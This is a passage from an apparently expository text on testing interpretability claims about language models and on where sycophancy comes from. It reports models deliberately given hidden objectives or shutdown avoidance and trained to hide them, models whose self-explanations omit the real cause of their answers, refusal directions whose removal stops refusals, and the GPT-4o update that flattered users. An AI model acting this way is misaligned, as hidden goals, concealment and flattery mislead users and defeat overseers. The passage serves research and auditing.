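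A prediction can also seem to succeed by luck. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in one common kind of study. They searched six small language models for small sets of attention heads, components that move information between words. Researchers usually try many sets on one batch of prompts and report any set that carries the answer on more than, say, 90% of them. When even the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, a batch of 100 prompts still led to a false report 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was 16%. If researchers try enough sets, one will pass by chance, so the batch used to choose it cannot also be a fair test of it.

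How many fresh cases does a fair test need? He and colleagues prove a lower limit. A procedure that accepts a false claim with probability at most α, and is sure to confirm a true one eventually, needs on average at least

number of trials = ln(1/α) / D

where D is the information per trial that separates the truth from the nearest way for the claim to be false. For the claim that one set of heads, chosen in advance, has a success rate p above a threshold t,

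D = p × ln(p/t) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

Let α be 0.05 and t be 90%. If the real success rate is 95%, D is 0.0167 and the test needs at least about 180 trials. If the real rate is 91%, D is 0.00057 and the test needs about 5,200. Reducing the gap between the real rate and t from five percentage points to one therefore requires 29 times as many trials. Authors who claim a slightly lower rate than they believe can need much less testing.

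He and colleagues used such calculations to register claims in advance. They recorded 223 claims about small sets of heads in seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted a range for the number of live interventions needed to confirm each claim. They confirmed 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89% of them. The high success rate is less surprising than it looks, because a search and a pilot study had already picked out promising sets. The accurate forecasts are more useful to other researchers, who could publish a theory with an estimate of how many interventions it would take to confirm it.

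A theory can predict held-out data correctly and still give the wrong cause. He et al. built two tiny networks, one with loops and one without, that respond identically to every input at a certain delay, so no number of tests on inputs and outputs at that delay can tell them apart. When they also recorded one unit inside the network, about 17 trials were enough to distinguish the two with odds of 20 to 1.

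### Intervention

Intervening on a model exposes theories that mistake a correlate of a behavior for its cause. Earlier research had suggested that a chat model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, and He and colleagues tested this on the five models in their study that refused most harmful requests. These models refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests before the direction was removed and at most 1.4% afterward. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. If the direction had merely accompanied refusals, neither change would have had this effect.

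The experiment does not show what the direction represents. It might represent "this request is harmful", or something closer to "begin with an apology", and both theories predict the results above. To distinguish between the theories, researchers would need cases where a model recognises harm without refusing, or apologises for another reason.

### When incompatible explanations all pass

Many different explanations can pass even strict causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could compute XOR in several ways, such as by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

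Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three units and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They could read the units of each circuit as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps should. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

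As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second.

These counts overstate the difficulty for a public theory. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only in which units carry it out, which doesn't matter to a user who wants to know when the model fails. They also used toy networks with more capacity than their tasks required. When they trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks, so a large model trained on many tasks might be less ambiguous. But a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, and no one has yet shown that the problem disappears in language models.

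Researchers can separate rival explanations with further interventions chosen for that purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example with the same structure as the earlier one, in which a model refuses whenever component A or component B is active. Researchers consider three explanations, that refusals depend on A alone, on B alone, or on either. They test each explanation on harmful prompts, which activate both components, by switching off any component it leaves out. All three reproduce the model's refusals perfectly. A preference for simplicity then eliminates the correct explanation, which includes both components, and keeps the other two.

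The researchers then force one component on while the model reads a harmless prompt:

| Explanation | Force A on | Force B on |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | refuses | complies |
| Only B matters | complies | refuses |
| Either is enough | refuses | refuses |
| What the model does | refuses | refuses |

Only the third explanation remains. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and finding them can take many interventions. He and colleagues needed at most about 45,000 interventions to confirm that some small set of heads was sufficient, but 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair of heads in a model.

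### Null controls and the dead salmon

A null control repeats an analysis where the claimed mechanism cannot exist, such as in a network with random weights. It exposes methods that produce positive results whatever they are applied to. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used such checks on saliency maps, heat maps of the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they showed that the maps can still look plausible when the classifier's weights are random.

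The paper includes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe identified positive reviews better than chance.

The correlations result from the same mistake as in the original salmon study. Out of 200 unrelated quantities, about ten will pass a 5% test by luck, and a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random weights scramble a sentence, but different words still produce different activations. A probe can learn which activations tend to occur in favourable reviews, so it can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

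A fairer test compares the trained network with many random ones. Researchers run the same analysis on B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01, and even 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for sentiment probes on BERT, using 1,000 review sentences. The trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it from the random networks at any layer, although the difference grew in the later ones. A probe's accuracy on this much data was therefore no evidence that training had put sentiment there, though this doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. In the same test with probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers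 passed.

Other findings hold in a weaker form. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that language models represent where places are in the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats one of their experiments on a small model, Pythia-160m, by training a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. A probe on the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the probe explained about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Training added some geographic information to the layers, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

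One control, a network with entirely random weights, shows what the architecture and the probe can achieve without any training. Another keeps the trained embeddings but randomizes the layers above them, which shows what the trained layers add. Both are fairly easy to outperform, and an explanation that does so can still identify the wrong variable.

### A stricter control for self-explanations

Claims about whether chatbots know why they gave an answer need a more specific control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked whether a model's explanation is computed from the real cause of its answer or made up from the answer alone.

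The experiment created a cause for the models' answers by stating before each multiple-choice question that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue made three small models choose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, from a baseline of about 22%. When asked afterward why they had chosen that option, the models cited the expert as a reason in 1.75% of cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.43% for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.43% for Qwen3-8B.

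These omissions don't show that the explaining computation ignored the cue, since it might have used the cue without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models in three ways, and gave each its own control:

- Attribution looks for a few components that carry most of the cue's effect. In preliminary work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components carried 91% of its effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as comparable components chosen at random. For the effect on the explanation, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.
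- Transport copies activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. This moved the measured output by 0.194. Copying from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from copying anything at all.
- Recovery looks for a direction in the activations that reveals which option the expert named. It worked extremely well in all three models, with R² between 0.94 and 0.97 on new questions, where 1 is perfect. The control checks whether removing this direction affects the explanation more than removing a direction that contains no information about the cue.

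The recovery test shows how much depends on the choice of control. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the direction had a clear effect, though it was only about 0.28% as large as the effect of actually changing the cue. Removing random directions with a similar geometry had reliably less effect, and many researchers would have stopped there. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had named. Removing this meaningless direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The rule, fixed before the test, was

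|effect of control direction| / |effect of cue direction| < 0.50

and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval had to satisfy it. The other two models also failed, one because the cue direction had no detectable effect and the other because its effect was negligible.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one of two interventions, but the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, which alone could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem with the pass and did not change the rule for passing. Results from the same model also show why held-out data matter. One effect was +0.0018 on the data used to settle the design, with a confidence interval above zero, but −0.0006 on the test data, with an interval that included zero.

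A failed control here means only that nobody has established that the explanation uses the cue. The computation might use it in a way these experiments did not examine, and larger models might behave differently. The scrambled control is also imperfect, because scrambling changes which pairs of options the procedure compares. Still, each of the three methods produced a favourable number that meant little without its control. A public theory that relies on a chatbot's account of its own reasons would need better evidence than these numbers.

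### Planted-truth tests

Null controls show how often a method finds a property that the model doesn't have. In a planted-truth test, researchers give a model a known property and ask other people, or an automated method, to find it, which shows how often they miss a property that the model does have.

The auditing game described earlier, from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), was a test of this kind. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. They first trained it on documents describing invented flaws in reward models, then on examples of a chatbot exploiting some of those flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws that the examples didn't cover, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. A fourth team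 could only send prompts and read the responses, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but the comparison is weak because only one team lacked it.

Results from one model with a planted behaviour are also weak evidence about other models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, which is generous because real auditors would also have to follow up the wrong guesses.

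| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steered the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent might neglect a tool, mistake noise for a signal, or see the right evidence but still not reach the right hypothesis. A method can therefore do well when researchers test it alone but contribute nothing to a correct theory.

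Pairing each model that has a planted behaviour with a clean one also tests for false alarms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five such pairs, with planted behaviours that included laziness and avoiding shutdown. The method trains a model to show a suspected behaviour by adjusting only a small share of its parameters, and measures how readily the model learns it. With 5% of the parameters, all five planted models learned their behaviour faster than the clean ones. Without the clean models, nobody could tell whether a behaviour was already there or was just easy to learn. The method can't suggest a theory, because somebody has to name the behaviour before it can be tested.

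### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A planted fault is often easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant it by briefly training a model on a single theme. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that in 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the theme could be read from the difference between the model's activations and those of the original, even on unrelated text. The paper describes these traces as "artificially strong" compared with what realistic training on varied data would leave, and recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training.

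The results of *AuditBench* also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of investigations when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The same tool helped much less when the model had learned from demonstrations, a difference that a single overall success rate would have hidden.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes two ways to measure how natural a model with a planted fault is. In the first, a judge compares the model's written reasoning on school mathematics problems with the original model's, and a score near 50% means that the judge can't tell them apart. In the second, researchers decode words from the difference in activations between the two models and measure what share of the words is relevant to the planted objective. A high share means that the fault is too easy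 to read.

Some natural faults may be easier to find than planted ones, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, while nobody trained ChatGPT to hide its mentions of goblins. A method's success rate on planted models is therefore a poor estimate of how often it will find real faults. The rate is more useful for rejecting methods, because a method that misses a strong planted trace will probably miss a faint natural one too.

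### Replication by others

Replication catches coding mistakes and analysis choices that happened to favour a theory, which are hard to notice in one's own work. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, neuroscience research groups that analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question got different results. Experiments on a published network are easier to replicate, because other researchers can repeat them on an identical copy.

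Repeating an experiment exactly does not reveal errors in its method. For example, if a second team trained the same probe on the same random version of BERT, it would also find sentiment. The repetition of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment was more informative because it added a control. It is best for a second team to repeat the original analysis first and then change the method or the data.

Applying a theory to a different network is riskier. He and colleagues studied five models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random starting points. All were at least 98.9% accurate at choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Some needed two attention heads to carry the answer on more than 95% of prompts, and others needed three. Finding three heads in one model would therefore not refute a theory that another model needs two.

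### Four families of method

Lee and colleagues ask whether common interpretability methods meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses identify the same mechanism, including on somewhat different inputs. It is predictive if it says what will happen in cases that nobody has examined. They rate four families of method:

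| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

A concept bottleneck model has to predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and base its output on them. "Attention" here refers to heat maps of how much weight a model gives each word. Sparse autoencoders do badly on reproducibility partly because two trained on the same data can learn different features. Lee and colleagues also cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

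None of the four families meets all three standards, which is a reason for caution, but the individual ratings are judgements in a position paper, not results of a common test, and some are open to dispute. A claim based on an attention heat map is falsifiable if it includes a prediction that blocking attention to one word will change the answer, so the "no" applies to the way people usually use these maps. The "yes" for probing also gives limited reassurance, because a probe can find sentiment quite reproducibly even in random networks.

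### A worked test plan

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise doctors' notes, and the summaries sometimes leave out drug allergies. An analyst proposes that the model tends to omit an allergy when the note mentions it outside a section headed "Allergies", because the summaries in its fine-tuning data took allergies only from that section. The theory covers the current version of the model and English notes of up to two pages. The main rival theory is that the model omits whatever comes late in a note, and that doctors who don't use the heading tend to mention allergies at the end.

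The analyst publishes this plan before running any of the tests:

1. Fit: compare the known omissions with a sample of correct summaries. If the allergy was outside the section equally often in both, abandon the theory.
2. Held-out prediction: mark which of 400 new notes are likely to lose an allergy, then run the model on all of them. If the marked notes lose allergies no more often than the others, abandon the theory.
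3. Intervention: take 400 notes with an "Allergies" section and change only that heading to "Background", leaving every sentence where it was. The theory predicts that omissions will rise by at least 10 percentage points. The rival predicts no change.
4. Null control: in a second copy of each note, change a different heading, such as "Diet", to "Background". If this causes half as many extra omissions or more, the effect is not specific to allergies.
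5. Planted truth: fine-tune two copies of a small open model, one on summaries that take allergies only from the section and one on summaries that take them from anywhere. Another analyst, who doesn't know which copy is which, has to identify them using tests 3 and 4.
6. Replication: give the plan to a second hospital, which repeats tests 2 to 4 on its own notes.

The result that would refute the theory is a rise in test 3 whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 10 points. Let b be the number of notes that lose the allergy only after the heading changes, c the number that lose it only before, and n the total. Then

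rise = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. If b is 92 and c is 8, the rise is 21 points, with an interval from 16.6 to 25.4, and the theory passes. If b is 20 and c is 8, the rise is 3 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.6. The analyst could truthfully report that the heading has a statistically significant effect, but the theory promised at least 10 points and has failed.

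The claim about the fine-tuning data needs a separate experiment, because Test 5 can show that such data can produce the behavior, but not that they did so in the hospital's model. To test the claim, the developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning with summaries that include allergies from anywhere in a note. If the new model omits allergies outside the section as often as the old one, the analyst was wrong about the cause. The hospital could still ask its doctors to use the heading, but the developer would have to find another way to fix the model.

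## What happened when accepted theories were tested again?

Few researchers publish a test plan before they explain a model's behaviour, so a theory can become widely accepted before anyone tests it strictly. This happened with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter or defer to users. For several years the usual explanation was that preference training causes it, because people prefer answers that agree with them. In 2026 several groups tested this explanation on copies of open models saved at each stage of training and found that much of the behaviour was present before preference training began.

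### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains what the company thought had gone wrong.

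The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

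In an invented example of how this could happen, the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above flattery, and each of two new signals scores flattery two points above the correction. If one new signal makes up 20% of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the correction leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If both new signals make up 20% each, flattery leads by 0.2 points, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. Testing each new signal on its own would therefore not reveal that the combination rewards flattery.

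The explanation is coherent, but OpenAI reported no ablation to support it. Fully testing three changes would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination. The timing is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but OpenAI withdrew every change at once, so the withdrawal can't show which ones mattered. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its post gives no figure for how much the behaviour increased. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

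### The wider theory

The idea that preference training causes sycophancy in general comes in large part from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

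Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

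log-odds that people prefer A to B = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

where φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and α is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

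This shows that the data contained an incentive for sycophancy, but not how much the incentive changed any model. Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence on that. The model repeated users' mistakes less often when they drew up to 32 responses per question and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, but it repeated them more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was also present before that training began, so they thought that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably contributed too. They concluded only that human preferences were likely to be part of the cause, but many later papers treated those preferences as the main cause.

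### Amplification

In February 2026 a mathematical account showed how preference training could increase sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) Let p be the probability that the model agrees with the user before this training. In their idealised setting,

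change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. The reward for a response is r, and β sets how heavily training weights reward. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training (p = 0.2) and m₁ is twice m₀, the change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.2, or about 13 percentage points, so the model now agrees 33% of the time. The same training makes the model less sycophantic if m₁ is smaller than m₀, and changes nothing if p is zero.

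To find out which case is common, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. They instructed the model to endorse the mistake in half of the responses and correct it in the other half, then scored them all with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and corrections did on most of the others. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic where endorsements had the higher average and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

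The formula takes p as given, so it can't explain where the behaviour came from. A theory of origin identifies the stage of training at which a behaviour first appears, while a theory of amplification explains why a later stage strengthens it. The popular version of the preference theory combined the two, but Shapira and colleagues support only the theory of amplification.

### Testing each stage of training

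Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the origin in three open models with three to eight billion parameters. Their developers had published a copy from each main stage of training. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on each copy:

- SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user disputes it.
- The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with a user who has described their own views.
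- ELEPHANT measures how often a model's advice protects the user's self-image, for instance by validating someone whom readers of an online forum judged to be in the wrong.

The scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. A base model has finished pretraining but has had no SFT.

| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
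| SycEval: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| ELEPHANT: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

In all nine comparisons, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was about +0.3 percentage points.

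The figure of 92% slightly overstates the result. In the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would still agree with them about half the time, so only the part of a score above 50 reflects sycophancy. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above that level after SFT and 42.0 points above it after preference training. So 83% of the effect was already present before preference training. OLMo 3's opinion score rose by a further 11.7 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning, which came after preference training and rewarded verifiably correct answers instead of preferred ones. This was the model's largest increase on that test.

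Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they found a direction in the activations that increased sycophancy when added, then measured how strongly each training example activated it. On average, SFT examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples did in two of the three models, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. In all three models, though, preferred responses activated it more than rejected ones, so the incentive that Sharma and colleagues described was present here too. Nobody retrained a model without the suspect SFT examples, and Yang and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

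Their most important caveat is that larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizeable share of the SFT data. People's preferences may therefore have reached the small models through SFT, much as OpenAI suspected its models' own goblins had. The experiment identifies the stage at which these three models became sycophantic, but human preferences could still be the ultimate source.

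### Do base models give in?

In the first three rows of the table, base models abandon correct answers very readily. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study covered 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each consisting of a base model and its trained descendants. It distinguished deference, which is following a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B", from capitulation, which is dropping an answer already given when the user objects.

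They measured deference on multiple-choice questions by reading the probability of each option. A model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the option the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a suggestion has a push of 2 on both a base model with a lead of 1 and a released model with a lead of 4. Only the base model changes its answer. Training has made the model more certain, and so harder to correct when it is wrong, but the suggestion moves it just as much. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that training had reduced deference.

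Yao and colleagues found that base models already give more weight to some sources than to others, for example to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. They made ten such comparisons for each base model and its released descendants on four sets of questions, and the base model and its descendants favored the same source in 196 of 200 cases. But part of this may not be deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which is not an endorsement, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim.

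The results for capitulation were quite different. Base models mostly kept their answers after the challenge "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". When the researchers grouped the questions by the model's initial certainty, the base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in every group, except for one model on its less certain answers. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they were least certain of. Preference training had inconsistent effects, since Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 capitulated more after every stage.

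A third group used a different method and found capitulation before SFT in most lineages. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on short moral stories, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, once as "wrong" and once as "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the verdict without giving a reason, or made a neutral remark. Huang and Cai counted verdict changes as capitulation only to the extent that they exceeded those after the neutral remark. This control was essential because one OLMo 3 checkpoint changed its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone.

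| | First answer | What the user says next | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | the model's own, in free text | four rebuttals, each more forceful, the last with a citation | 59% to 78% on SycEval |
| Yao and colleagues | the model's own correct choice | an objection with no reason or alternative | mostly keep their answer |
| Huang and Cai | a verdict written by the researchers | the opposite opinion, or a challenge with no reason | most already give in |

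Of these results, the high SycEval scores are the weakest evidence of sycophancy. The score counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal, including changes that a base model might have made after any second message. Base models are bad at conversation, and Yang and colleagues had to discard responses in which the models invented new questions. SmolLM3's score also fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during a later phase of its pretraining, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. A stable habit carried from pretraining into SFT would probably not fall and rise like this.

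The other two results are easier to reconcile. A model presumably assigns its own correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Huang and Cai planted two verdicts, one of which the model usually would not have chosen, so that verdict may have been easier to change. Unlike a bare objection, the opposite opinion also names another verdict. When Yao and colleagues had the user name another answer, even the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time.

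Models called "base models" also differ in how they were trained. Late in pretraining, OLMo 3's developers added data that included instructions and responses. Within 2,000 training steps, the extra changes of verdict after an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points. Apertus, another open model, changed little until supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when its figure rose from 10 to 27. Both cases suggest that models learn to give in from examples of helpful assistants, whichever stage of training includes them. But Apertus's pretraining data already contained some instruction-style text, and a third model, K2-Horizon, gave in from its first published checkpoint. Huang and Cai did not isolate the cause.

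A sycophancy score is therefore hard to interpret without the conversation that produced it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, had already identified five ways of measuring the behaviour and warned that these differences limit comparisons between studies. None of the studies they reviewed had asked people whether the responses seemed sycophantic.

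Evidence from inside a model doesn't settle where sycophancy comes from either. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a direction for sycophancy after 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, and adding it still made the released model more sycophantic. They found a direction for "evil" just as early. A model trained on text about flatterers and villains can probably imitate both, but this doesn't mean it behaves like either by default.

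### Where a model gives in

Preference training does matter in a way that the average score doesn't show. Huang and Cai also recorded how strongly each model gave in on each story. Averaged over all stories, this tendency changed only modestly between base and release, by a median of 11 percentage points up or down. But a base model's behaviour was a poor guide to which stories its released version would give in on. On routes that included SFT, the released model's pattern across stories formed partly during SFT and was mostly in place by the end of preference training.

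Models from the same base can have different weak points. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model share a base, but in the peanut story, the opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai also tried to identify the 20% of stories on which a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 was most vulnerable to an opposing opinion. A list made from the model's own preference-trained checkpoint was right 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a list made from a related model with the same base and the 20% expected from random choice. A user who needs to know which answers to distrust would get more help from such a list than from an average.

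### A second look at the preferences

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined the human feedback. They separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user needed correcting, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers online, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

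Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. On moral claims that the grading model judged invalid, it was 3.4 in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So some groups of people reward misplaced agreement, while others slightly penalise it.

These figures weaken the claim that people generally prefer flattery, but not the claim that models learn flattery from people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if users are usually right, answers that agree with them can be rewarded for being correct, and a model may still learn that agreement itself is rewarded. Like the asthma rule, this would be a shortcut, because it would fail when the user was wrong.

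The differences between datasets may also depend on who rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because people tend to reward agreement with their own mistakes. Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to their own questions, as do ChatGPT users who click thumbs up or down. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their questions, their raters and the models that wrote the responses. Researchers could test the conjecture directly by having both the people who wrote the prompts and people who didn't rate the same responses.

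Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two influences that require no biased human ratings. In one experiment, they trained a small model for 1,000 steps on scores from an automated judge. The model inappropriately agreed 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when the instructions suppressed them. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. In the other experiment, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. No training took place between the two conditions, so a theory that covers only training would miss this effect.

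### Which claims survive?

In the open models in these studies, sycophancy was present before preference training began, so preference training can't be its origin. Cleaning up the preference ratings alone therefore seems unlikely to eliminate it. Developers would probably do better to examine the SFT data as well, though nobody has yet shown by retraining how much this would help.

The theory of amplification has held up better. It has a mechanism, a condition that researchers can measure before training, and a successful prediction about which prompts will draw more sycophantic responses after training. It is also compatible with the small average changes that Yang and colleagues found, because increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. Any statement of the theory should include that preference training can also reduce sycophancy.

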